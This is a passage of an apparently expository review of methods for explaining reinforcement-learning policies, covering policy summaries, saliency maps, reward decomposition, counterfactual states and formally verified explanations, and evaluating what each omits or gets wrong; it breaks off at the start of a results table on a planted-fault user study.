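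In Siu and colleagues' experiment, presenting specifications as decision trees did not significantly help people judge them. But those trees described requirements for a game, not the behaviour of a policy, so the result may not apply to policies written as decision trees.

Readability also depends on where the inputs come from. Anyone can understand a question about the ball's height, but recent readable policies for games often rely on a separate neural network to find the objects in the image. If that network locates the ball incorrectly, someone reading the tree won't see the error.

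## How do summaries show a whole policy, and what do they omit?

A decision tree with hundreds of nodes describes its policy exactly but takes too long to read. A policy summary is short because it omits most of the behaviour. The usual method is to run the policy, record what happens, and reduce the recordings to what a person can take in within a few minutes. The rule for choosing what to keep largely determines which failures the reader won't see.

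### Clips of the moments that matter most

Anyone could watch complete runs instead, but Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that a self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic, and that viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, picks out short clips, much as a sports scout might cut together a player's matches. It scores the importance of each state s by the agent's own Q-values:

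I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

The score is high if a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's expected return. VIPER, the method for extracting decision trees, uses the same difference to choose its training states.

Amir and Amir tested this on agents that play a version of Pac-Man. The program ran each agent for 50 games and kept a list of five clips. When the agent reached a state that scored higher than the lowest on the list, a clip of the new state replaced that one. Each clip showed 40 steps, ten of them after the important state. Participants choosing an agent to play on their behalf picked the better one significantly more often after watching these clips than after watching random clips or the start of the agent's play.

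The five highest-scoring states may all be narrow escapes from a ghost. To avoid this repetition, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and can replace only that one. A less important state of a different kind can therefore stay on the list. Summaries made this way improved participants' choices further.

The score is misleading when the agent's Q-values are wrong. Suppose a robot's sensors miss a low obstacle directly ahead, and its Q-values are 5.0 for going forward, 4.9 for left and 4.8 for right. The state scores only 0.2, although going forward ends in a crash. With the correct value of −1 for going forward, the score would have been 5.9. The error that causes the crash also lowers the state's score, so the summary omits the crash unless it appears in a clip chosen for another state.

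Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score has significant limitations, including its sensitivity to the number of available actions. If an engineer adds a "shut down" action worth 0 in every state, a state whose best action is worth 5 scores at least 5, even if all the other original actions are just as good. Later versions, such as the one in *I Don't Think So* (2021), subtract the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. This solves the shutdown problem, but if there is a wall ahead and turning left and turning right are each worth 1.5, the score is zero, however bad it would be to go forward. For the robot that misses the low obstacle, this change lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.1.

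Other extensions add information to the clips or choose them differently. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the clips with a breakdown of the Q-values by source of reward. For the low obstacle, this breakdown could show that the robot's Q-values include no collision penalty, but only if the algorithm selects that state. *I Don't Think So* compares two agents by showing clips of moments when they would choose different actions. A second robot that detects the obstacle would choose a different action from the first, but one with the same faulty sensors would also drive forward, so the summary would omit that moment.

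A summary can also miss a failure because of when its clips start and end. To keep clips from overlapping, HIGHLIGHTS doesn't start a new one for 50 steps after the last important state, but the clip showing that state ends ten steps after it. The summary therefore omits a more dangerous moment 20 steps after that state. If a car speeds up too early and hits a wall 15 steps later, a clip centred on the moment it speeds up ends before the crash.

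### Drawing the policy as a graph

Topin and Veloso summarise a policy as a graph of similar states, which they call an abstract policy graph. They describe each state by yes-or-no features, such as "obstacle ahead", and build the graph as follows:

1. Collect recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Discard those in which the current policy would have acted differently.
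2. Group the transitions by action.
3. Calculate how important each feature is within each group, and split the group that contains the most important feature into states with and without that feature.
4. Repeat step 3 until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.
5. Draw arrows between the groups, labelled with the share of transitions that lead from one to the other.

The importance of a feature is the size, ignoring any minus sign, of

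(q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average state-values V of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are those states' shares of the group.

Suppose the states in which a robot goes forward have an average value of 8 without an obstacle and 2 with one, because the robot often crashes. If an obstacle is present in 10% of the transitions, its importance is 6 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 1.8. If it is present in only 0.01%, its importance is about 0.06. With a threshold of 0.1, the common obstacle gets its own node, but the rare one stays in the ordinary "forward" node. The same happens to any obstacle present in fewer than about one in 3,600 transitions.

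Topin and Veloso interpret the threshold as a limit on how much changing one feature can be expected to change the state's value. This is wrong for rare features, because importance is the change in average value multiplied by √(p₀p₁), which is at most a half and approaches zero as a feature becomes rarer. In the example, the obstacle changes the average value by 6, but its importance is 0.06.

Grouping by action first makes this more likely to hide faults than correct behaviour. If the policy turns away from a rare obstacle, step 2 puts that transition in the "turn" group, separate from ordinary forward driving. If the policy fails to react, the transition stays in the "forward" group, where it can be lost among ordinary driving. If the agent's value estimates also do not account for the obstacle, q₀ equals q₁ and the importance is zero, however common the obstacle is.

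The probability on each arrow is also an average over the states in a node. If half of those states always lead to the left corridor and the other half always lead to the right, the graph shows a 50% chance of each, even though the policy is not random. Using the graph to predict several steps ahead also requires assuming that the next node depends only on the current one, not on how the agent got there.

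Topin and Veloso evaluated their method on a simulated manufacturing task, where making one item may require others as parts. With 15 items, there are 32,768 possible states. The method correctly determined whether a feature mattered in a given state in more than 93% of cases when given transitions from 10% of the states, and in 98.7% when given transitions from 80%. Predictions of later actions from the graph were consistently correct when the actions' effects were certain, but became gradually less accurate over more steps when chance determined which parts were used up. The graph also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion.

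No people took part in this evaluation. The policies came from an exact planning method instead of a neural network, and each run started from a state chosen uniformly at random from the unfinished states. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the graph represents situations that a trained network almost never encounters.

Other summaries describe the order in which agents reach goals. Saulières mentions one that lists the landmarks, or milestones, that an agent tries to reach. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, draw diagrams for teams of agents that act independently. Each node is a completed task, labelled with the agents that did it, and arrows show which tasks came first. If one robot puts out a fire and another clears a path before they rescue someone together, the diagram shows both tasks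 before the rescue but doesn't show which of the two came first.

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagram is complete, but only in the sense that it contains every task the agents completed in one recorded run. To show what the agents may do in future, they suggest simulating many runs and presenting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. If the agents rescue everyone in 97 of 100 runs and leave someone behind in the other three, the most frequent diagram may well show everyone being rescued.

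### Looking for rare and difficult moments

A summary can also seek out situations that the agent seldom encounters. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) count how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. They combine these counts with the agent's value estimates to select several types of moment:

- Frequent and infrequent situations are the states with the highest and lowest visit counts.
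- Certain and uncertain situations depend on how consistently the agent chooses the same action. If it chooses each of N actions with probability p, its uncertainty is −Σ p ln p / ln N. This is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it chooses all the actions equally often. With four actions, an agent that alternates between two of them scores 0.5.
- Minima are states whose value is no higher than that of any state observed to follow them, and maxima are states whose value is no lower.
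- Sequences show a likely path from a minimum to a maximum.

Searching for infrequent situations could find the low obstacle that HIGHLIGHTS misses, provided the robot encountered it at least once during recording. But most of the summaries that Sequeira and Gervasio tested had only four clips, and many rare situations are harmless, so the summary might leave the obstacle out. The other types of moment are less likely to reveal the fault, because a robot that always drives into the obstacle counts as certain, and a sequence that ends at a maximum will usually show the robot overcoming a difficulty.

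Counting visits works only if the same states recur. Sequeira and Gervasio trained agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents observed four features with six possible values each, so there were at most 1,296 different observations. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every image would have a count of one. For images, Sequeira and Gervasio suggest training a model to estimate how familiar each one is.

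They also tested how the choice of clips affects people's judgement, using answers from 77 participants who watched clips of three Frogger agents. Clips of only minima or only uncertain situations made the best agent look worse than it was. No single type of moment gave an accurate impression of all three agents. Combining frequent and infrequent situations worked comparatively well, but including one clip of every type did not and left participants the least confident in their answers.

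### Letting the viewer choose the clips

With ASQ-IT, a tool for querying an agent's recorded behaviour, the viewer decides what to look for. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, demonstrate it on a car driving along a simulated highway. The viewer uses drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. Someone might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car the whole time. The program turns this into a temporal logic formula:

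(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4)

This is a version of temporal logic for finite sequences, since every clip has an end.

An expert first defines statements such as "lane 1" and "behind", and the program marks which of them are true in each recorded state. The program then translates the formula into automata. One automaton reads the recording forwards until it finds the end of a match, and another reads backwards from there to find the start. The program reads the recording at most twice.

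Like ASQ-IT, a model checker uses temporal logic and automata, but it explores every run that a model allows, while ASQ-IT searches only recorded runs. If a viewer asks for clips that end in a collision and gets none, the car may never collide, or the recording may be too short. Amitai and colleagues note that recording more runs lets the tool find more clips.

The menus also limit the search. Participants in a usability study asked for ways to specify the car's speed, its distance from other cars and where those cars are. Users can ask how the car behaves on a wet road only if the expert has defined "wet road".

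The 40 participants had no background in AI. They matched queries to clips and written descriptions, with four options per question, and about 90% of their answers were correct on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Recognising the right query among four is easier than judging everything a formula permits, the task that Siu and colleagues' participants often got wrong.

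### Summaries written by a language model

Viewers of clips have to work out the pattern in an agent's behavior themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) instead had the language model GPT-4 Turbo describe the pattern in words. Their agents moved around small grids, for example to find a key and unlock a door. A program called a captioner translated each observation and action into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo received these sentences for 50 runs per agent, along with a description of the task and instructions for writing a summary.

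The model wrote ten summaries, and a program converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Admoni and colleagues averaged these lists and kept the summary fifth closest to the average. They found that summaries near the average were more general and those further away more specific. The chosen summary will therefore probably omit a rare failure that appears in only one of the ten.

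A written summary can state a pattern that a viewer might overlook. One summary described an agent that could see only nearby squares as following the wall on its right. To check such claims, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the model's points, counting partial matches as half. They rejected some claims, including one that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

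These scores measure agreement with students who had watched two minutes of video, so a fault that both the students and the model missed would not lower them. A description can also be broadly accurate and still omit failures. According to the main points that Admoni and colleagues list from one agent's summary, the agent unlocks the door efficiently, taking 15 to 25 steps on average and earning close to the maximum reward. In 500 test runs, it failed 7% of the time. At that rate, we would expect three or four failures in the 50 recorded runs, but the listed points include none.

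In a study with 192 people, about three quarters thought the text summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding an agent's behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, those given text did not do significantly better than those given clips. For the agent with limited vision, those given text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

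### How people fill the gaps

A summary is useful only if readers can predict what the agent will do in situations the summary doesn't show. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of doing this. In imitation, the reader finds a similar situation in the summary and assumes the agent will act the same way. In goal inference (inverse reinforcement learning), the reader works out what the agent is trying to achieve and predicts the actions that would achieve it.

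Both can go wrong. For example, someone who watches clips of CoinRun's training levels may wrongly infer that the agent wants the coin.

Lage and colleagues wrote one program that picks the best examples for imitating the agent and another that picks the best examples for inferring its goal. They tested the summaries on simulated readers and on 147 people. Each person saw one summary and predicted nine of the agent's actions in situations the summary didn't show. The tasks were a simulation of HIV treatment with four possible drug choices and a grid of coloured squares with five possible actions.

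| Task | Summary chosen for | Correct: simulated imitation | Correct: simulated goal inference | Correct: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | Goal inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The simulated readers did much better with summaries chosen for their way of reading. People showed the same effect on the HIV task, where 78% described using imitation and the summaries chosen for imitation worked significantly better. On the grid task, the type of summary made no significant difference. There, 27% of people described using goal inference, 15% described using imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify.

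Participants who described inferring a goal on the grid got 66% right, while those who described imitation got 27%. But they chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect how well they understood the task. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions explained that only the colours mattered.

People did better than random guessing, which would give 25% on the HIV task and 20% on the grid. But even the best group was wrong more than half the time, although its summaries were designed to help people predict the agent's actions. HIGHLIGHTS selects clips by importance and doesn't optimise them for prediction. A viewer may therefore form a mistaken belief about the agent even if every clip is accurate.

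### Failures that are not in the recording

All these methods start from recorded behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS used 50 games and SySLLM used 50 runs per agent. If a policy fails in one run in a thousand, 50 runs have about a 5% chance of containing a failure.

A summary that shows no failures is not evidence that the policy never fails. Recording more runs makes it more likely that a failure is recorded, but the algorithm must also select that failure for the summary. If a complete search of 1,000 independent runs finds no collision, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about 0.3%, provided that the search would recognise a collision. Five clips from the same runs do not support that conclusion, because the algorithm may have left out recorded collisions.

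More recordings don't help if they all come from the same conditions, such as CoinRun levels that always have the coin at the right-hand end.

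## How are single decisions explained, and do the explanations match the network?

Someone watching clips of a robot may see it turn left in an empty corridor and want to know why. A local explanation may mark the parts of the input that influenced the decision, break down the value of each action, or show a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently.

Any of these explanations can look convincing and still be wrong. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes. Frameworks exist for evaluating explanations, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) points out that they mainly suit methods that rate the inputs of static classifiers and do not apply directly to policies.

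### Blurring part of the picture

A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of the input to which a decision is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make such maps for agents that play video games:

1. Run the network on the original image and record its scores for the actions.
2. Blur a small region of the image and run the network again.
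3. Measure how much the scores changed. The larger the change, the more salient the region.
4. Repeat this for regions all over the image.

Suppose the scores for left, right and fire are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.6 and 0.5. If saliency is half the sum of the squared differences, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1.0² + 0.6²) = 0.68. If blurring a patch of background changes only one score, by 0.1, that patch's saliency is 0.005.

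This takes little computation, since an image of 80 by 80 pixels with one region every five pixels in each direction needs 256 extra runs of the network and no solver. Greydanus and colleagues make separate maps for the actor, which chooses the actions, and the critic, which estimates future reward.

Other methods differ mainly in step 2. Jacobian saliency uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Its maps were generally poor, so Greydanus and colleagues developed the blurring method. Object saliency covers a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour.

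Blurring can miss parts of the image that affected the decision. It does not change an area of uniform colour, so empty space has no saliency even if the agent turned that way because no enemy was there. It can also miss two parts of the image when either alone would produce the same score. Suppose the score for turning is the larger of two numbers, each computed from a different part of the same wall. If both numbers are 1, blurring either part leaves the score at 1, so the map marks neither part, although the decision depends entirely on the wall.

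### One Q-value for each source of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain a decision by what the agent expects to gain or lose from it. A designer first divides the reward into types with a clear meaning. For the Turtlebot, these could be progress towards the target, reaching it, colliding, and taking time. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

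Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

After each step, training moves each part towards

r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of that type, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest total Q-value there. All the parts must assume the same next action. Otherwise the progress part might assume that the robot drives on while the collision part assumes that it turns away, and the sum would not describe any one policy.

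Suppose the target is one metre away, behind a narrow gap. If the robot goes forward, it crashes in the gap in 20% of runs, after covering 30 centimetres. If it turns left, it takes a safe detour. The detour takes 100 steps, compared with an average of 30 through the gap. With the Turtlebot's reward and no discounting, the correct Q-values are:

| Source of reward | Left | Forward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
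| Progress | 3.00 | 2.58 | +0.42 |
| Reaching the target | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Collision | 0.00 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Time | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Total | 3.90 | 3.15 | +0.75 |

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the list of differences a reward difference explanation. The list becomes long when there are many types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also propose a minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here, the only disadvantage of turning left is 0.07 for time. Any one of the three advantages outweighs it, and the largest is progress.

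The shortest explanation is therefore that turning left makes more progress. This is true but misleading, because the robot loses progress in the gap only when it crashes. If the designer had included the lost progress in the collision penalty, the explanation would have been about collisions.

If the agent always chooses the action with the highest total, it used these numbers to make its choice, which strongly supports their faithfulness. But they are still estimates. They can show that the network predicts few crashes, but not which sensor readings led to that prediction or whether it is correct. An agent that learned from a single total reward doesn't have these numbers, so someone has to retrain it or train extra networks to estimate the parts. If extra networks are used, their estimates may differ from the agent's own.

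*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead presents a method that learns what to expect at each future time step after a given action. In the robot example, it could show that the risk of a collision is concentrated around the moment the robot enters the gap. The method also learns this for actions the agent would not choose, so a person can compare them with the chosen action.

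### Drawing a situation in which the agent acts differently

A counterfactual state is a minimally changed state in which the agent would have chosen a different action. For a robot with seven distance sensors, a program can look for the smallest change in the readings that leads to a different action. With images, the smallest change may be noise that people cannot see, so it doesn't explain the decision to them. Olson, Khanna and colleagues therefore train additional networks to generate realistic Atari screens (*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, 2021).

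The agent's network turns the last four frames of the game into 256 numbers, its internal state, and calculates a probability for each action from them. Olson and colleagues add an encoder, which compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and a generator, which redraws the frame from these 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.

The generator could ignore the probabilities if the 16 numbers contained everything it needs. To prevent this, a third network learns to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and training changes the encoder until those predictions fail. Anything in the picture closely tied to the agent's choice then has to come from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

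To explain why the agent moved left and not right, a program searches for the nearest internal state in which it would probably move right. It minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(right | z))

where z₀ is the original internal state, z is the new one and p(right | z) is the probability of moving right. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as moving right becomes more likely. Most combinations of 256 numbers don't correspond to any situation in the game, so the search uses a compressed version with 128 numbers, which another pair of networks has learned from states that did occur. The generator then draws the new frame from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

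In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right in the generated picture, where one enemy is missing. In Seaquest, the agent, which controls a submarine, would turn round and fire if an enemy appeared on its left. Another generated Seaquest picture wrongly shows the submarine in two places at once, which never happened in the training data.

Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders images from 1 to 6. Generated images averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Olson and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the generated images look real, especially with a gap of almost one point.

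A realistic picture can also be unfaithful. The search changes the agent's internal state, but a separate network, the generator, produces the picture. If an enemy is usually missing when the agent moves right, the generator may remove an enemy even though the agent was reacting to something else.

The new picture can't be checked by giving it to the agent, because the agent needs four frames and the generator draws only one. Olson and colleagues warn that such a check would also not be enough, since the new action can have a high probability even when the image is clearly fake or differs from the original only by invisible noise. They evaluated the pictures with people instead, and found that the pictures helped participants identify a faulty agent.

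### What researchers concluded from saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps. They found 11 papers, from a pool of 90, that used the maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all about Atari games.

In all 46 claims, researchers took the salient areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. For example, one claim about a racing game was that the agent recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race. Only three of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence. For one, the researchers provided more saliency maps from other runs. For the other two, they changed what was on the screen, for example by adding an object.

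Some of the claims seem hard to test. In one case, researchers concluded that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation would count against a "misunderstanding". They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. Researchers can then design an experiment for each part.

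### Changing the game instead of the pixels

The game would never display a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may not reflect how the network behaves in play. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move an object and redraws the screen correctly. If an agent has learned a general concept, the saliency should follow the object to its new position. They tested three hypotheses of this kind, using Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency.

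In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows, and one of the best-known claims about Atari agents is that they learn to aim at such tunnels. The saliency maps strongly highlight the tunnel, but its saliency depends on where it is, so the maps are poor evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient for shifts in one direction and more salient for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

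The second hypothesis concerned Amidar, in which the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

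- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four interventions changed how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early. But the saliency of the score stayed very close to its original pattern. Across the interventions, the correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant. Someone who looked only at the saliency maps would not have known which interventions reduced the reward most.

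The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. The researchers had this impression from watching the maps, but measurements over 1,000 frames did not support it. Saliency had a statistically significant relationship with distance for only two of the five enemies, and in opposite directions. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant.

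The experiments supported none of the three hypotheses as stated. The study is limited to two games, one training algorithm and hypotheses that Atrey and colleagues formulated themselves. The Breakout experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't rule out that the agent aims at some tunnels. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that a convincing saliency map can suggest a wrong explanation.

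Some saliency maps may not depend on what the network has learned. Olson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which some saliency methods gave the same results after researchers randomised the network's parameters.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. The Amidar experiment supports this use. A tester who watched the agent play would have little reason to tamper with the displayed score. The map highlighted the score, and the experiment then showed that the agent depends on it, even though it has no effect on the maze or the enemies. This doesn't establish that the agent uses the score to find its way, since it may simply play badly on screens unlike those in training, but an engineer would want to know about the dependence in either case.

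### Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can check a claim about which inputs matter against all possible input values, instead of a few altered ones. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) define an explanation as a set of inputs that, if their values stay fixed, guarantee the same action whatever the other inputs are. To check a candidate set, the verifier searches for values of the other inputs that change the action. If it proves that there are none, the explanation is correct.

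The set of all inputs always passes this test, so the aim is to find a small set. The simplest method starts with all inputs and tries to remove them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the action still cannot change, the input stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. The result is minimal, meaning that no input can be removed from it, but a different set might be smaller. Bassan and colleagues give an example with three inputs that are each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, fixing the first two forces the decision, but so does fixing only the third. Someone who sees only the second explanation might wrongly conclude that the first two inputs have no influence.

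A formal explanation can also reveal a fault. Suppose a robot goes forward, and the verifier proves that the target's direction and the readings on the left are enough to guarantee this action. The robot would then go forward whatever the front sensor measured. If the allowed readings include an obstacle directly ahead, the explanation proves that the policy breaks the rule against driving into obstacles.

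### Explaining several steps at once

Bassan and colleagues also explain runs of several steps, where an explanation must force the whole sequence of actions. The explanation can leave out readings that earlier ones already determine. For example, the Turtlebot's sensors are 30 degrees apart, so when it turns by 30 degrees, each reading moves to the neighbouring sensor. Fixing one sensor's reading at the first step therefore fixes the neighbouring sensor's reading at the second.

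The direct approach joins one copy of the network per step, as whiRL does, and explains the whole chain at once, which can be very slow. Explaining each step separately is fast but ignores the connections between steps, so the explanations are large. Bassan and colleagues developed two better methods.

The first method goes through the run in order. While it tries to remove inputs from the first step, it keeps all the inputs of the later steps fixed. The later actions therefore cannot change, and the verifier needs to check only the first action. The method then does the same for each later step in turn. Each query contains only one copy of the network.

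The second method looks for the smallest possible explanation. It collects sets of inputs whose changes can alter at least one action. Any correct explanation must include at least one input from every such set, and the smallest selection that does so is the smallest explanation. These sets are often small and easy to find, because networks tend to be sensitive to small changes. When the program finds such a set at a late step, it works backwards to check whether the earlier steps could produce the changed values.

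They tested these methods on the Turtlebot and on GridWorld, in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The GridWorld networks had two layers of 8 units, and the Turtlebot networks had two layers of 32. The runs had up to 14 steps in GridWorld and up to 8 for the Turtlebot, with a time limit of three hours per step.

| Method | GridWorld: time | Inputs | Solved | Turtlebot: time | Inputs | Solved |
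|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal for each step separately | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal, whole chain | 304 s | 33 | 98% | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal, step by step in order | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Smallest, whole chain | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
| Smallest, working backwards | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

The times and numbers of inputs are averages over only the searches that finished, so methods that often ran out of time may have solved only the easier cases. Even so, working backwards was clearly the best way to find the smallest explanations. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 inputs were enough to force the entire path: part of the agent's location at the start and one obstacle sensor at the sixth step.

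Bassan and colleagues then compared their explanations with two popular methods that give no guarantee. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input, and SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Each method could choose as many inputs as the formal explanation contained. For a single decision, the inputs LIME chose forced the action in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of Turtlebot cases, and those SHAP chose did so in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method succeeded in more than 2.1% of cases.

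This test is demanding because the formal explanations were the smallest possible, so LIME and SHAP would fail if they picked even one unnecessary input. They also weren't designed to find sets of inputs that force a decision. They might have done better if allowed more inputs, but the results do show that a short list of the "most important" inputs usually doesn't determine what the network will do.

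### Why the guarantee has the verifier's limits

Computing a formal explanation takes many verification queries, while checking a single-decision property takes one. Removing inputs one at a time requires 9 queries for one Turtlebot decision and 6,400 for an image of 80 by 80 pixels. Finding the smallest explanation can take exponentially many. Each query can also be slow, because it is the same NP-hard problem as any other step-wise check. Bassan and colleagues' method works with verifiers other than the one they used, so faster verifiers will help, but the method can't explain networks that are too large to verify.

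If a query runs out of time, a program can leave the input being tested in the explanation. The explanation is still correct, but it may contain inputs that don't matter. In the worst case, it contains every input and explains nothing.

Like any other proof, the explanation can be wrong for the real robot because of rounding or an inaccurate model of the environment. Bassan and colleagues simplified the Turtlebot model by using runs in which every step except possibly the last was a turn, so the experiment provides little evidence about explaining how the robot drives.

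A correct explanation can still include more inputs than necessary, because it must hold for all values of the other inputs within their ranges, including combinations that no real room would produce. If the network's decision changes for one of these combinations, the explanation has to include an input that would never make a difference in practice.

### Looking inside the network on verified states

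In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) use the model checker Storm to find the states that matter for a property, then examine what the network does in those states.

Their main example is a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Storm proved that the trained policy completes both a first and a second job with probability 1. It also supplied the states involved, 12 for the first job and 206 for the second. Gross and Spieker ran the network on each set of states and recorded how active every neuron was, counting the inputs as neurons. They then drew a graph whose connections show how strongly the activities of each pair of neurons are correlated. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, gives a high rank to neurons that are strongly correlated with other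 high-ranking neurons.

The highest-ranking inputs for completing two jobs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. For completing one job, they were the fuel level, one coordinate of the destination and the number of jobs done. A correlation does not prove that an input affects the decision, so Gross and Spieker removed the connections leading out of these inputs and ran the model checker again. The probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, and the probability of completing one job fell to 0.

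Removing high-ranking inputs is a better test of faithfulness than looking at the graph, but the test lacks a comparison with low-ranking inputs. That comparison matters because removing almost any input might break a policy that has learned to rely on that input's usual values. Also, the first job always has the same destination, and the number of jobs done changes only when that job ends, so very few of the 12 states can have determined how these inputs ranked.

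The analysis found little difference between the situations it compared. A second algorithm grouped neurons that tend to be active together, and the groups were about 97% the same for one job and for two. Gross and Spieker then split the 206 states into 22 critical ones, where the best and worst Q-values differed by at least 100, and 184 others. The neuron groups for these two sets of states overlapped by about 93%. For a cleaning robot whose network had four layers of 512 neurons, the neuron groups for two properties overlapped by 95%, and the ranking of the inputs was identical.

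The network can be fairly large, because the program only has to run it on each state. The limit is the number of states the model checker can handle. The method also needs a model of the environment and a policy without memory. When no model is available, Gross and Spieker suggest collecting states from ordinary runs. The program could then analyse policies for much larger environments, but without the model checker's guarantee that every relevant state is included.

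## Do explanations help people find faults planted by experimenters?

A planted fault is a defect that experimenters build into an agent to see whether people find it. Because the experimenters know what the fault is, they can count how often people identify it. Olson and colleagues used this method to test their counterfactual states, which are generated pictures of game situations where a game-playing agent would have acted differently.

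### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues tried several ways to give a Space Invaders agent a fault that people would not notice just by watching it play. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers. Blocking the agent's view of the barriers made no difference, because it learned where they were. Finally, they blocked its view of the part of the screen that contains its own ship. This agent needed about three times as much training as the normal one but reached almost the same average score.

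None of the 60 participants was an expert in machine learning. Each played the game for five minutes and then watched each agent play one complete game. The researchers told them that one of the two agents had faulty sensors and asked which one, with "can't tell" as a third option. They also asked what the faulty agent could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

Participants then studied 20 game positions, ten for each agent. For each position they saw the original screen, a changed screen in which the agent would have acted differently, and a picture that highlighted the differences. They ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. At the end they saw a chart of how often they had ticked each object for each agent, and answered the first two questions again.

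Half of the participants saw generated pictures as the changed screens. The other half saw real frames, which a program had picked from 25 million recorded ones. Among the frames where the agent chose a different action, the program picked the one where the agent's internal state was most similar to its state in the original frame.

| Answers, out of 30 | Generated pictures: before | After | Real frames: before | After |
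|---|---|---|---|---|
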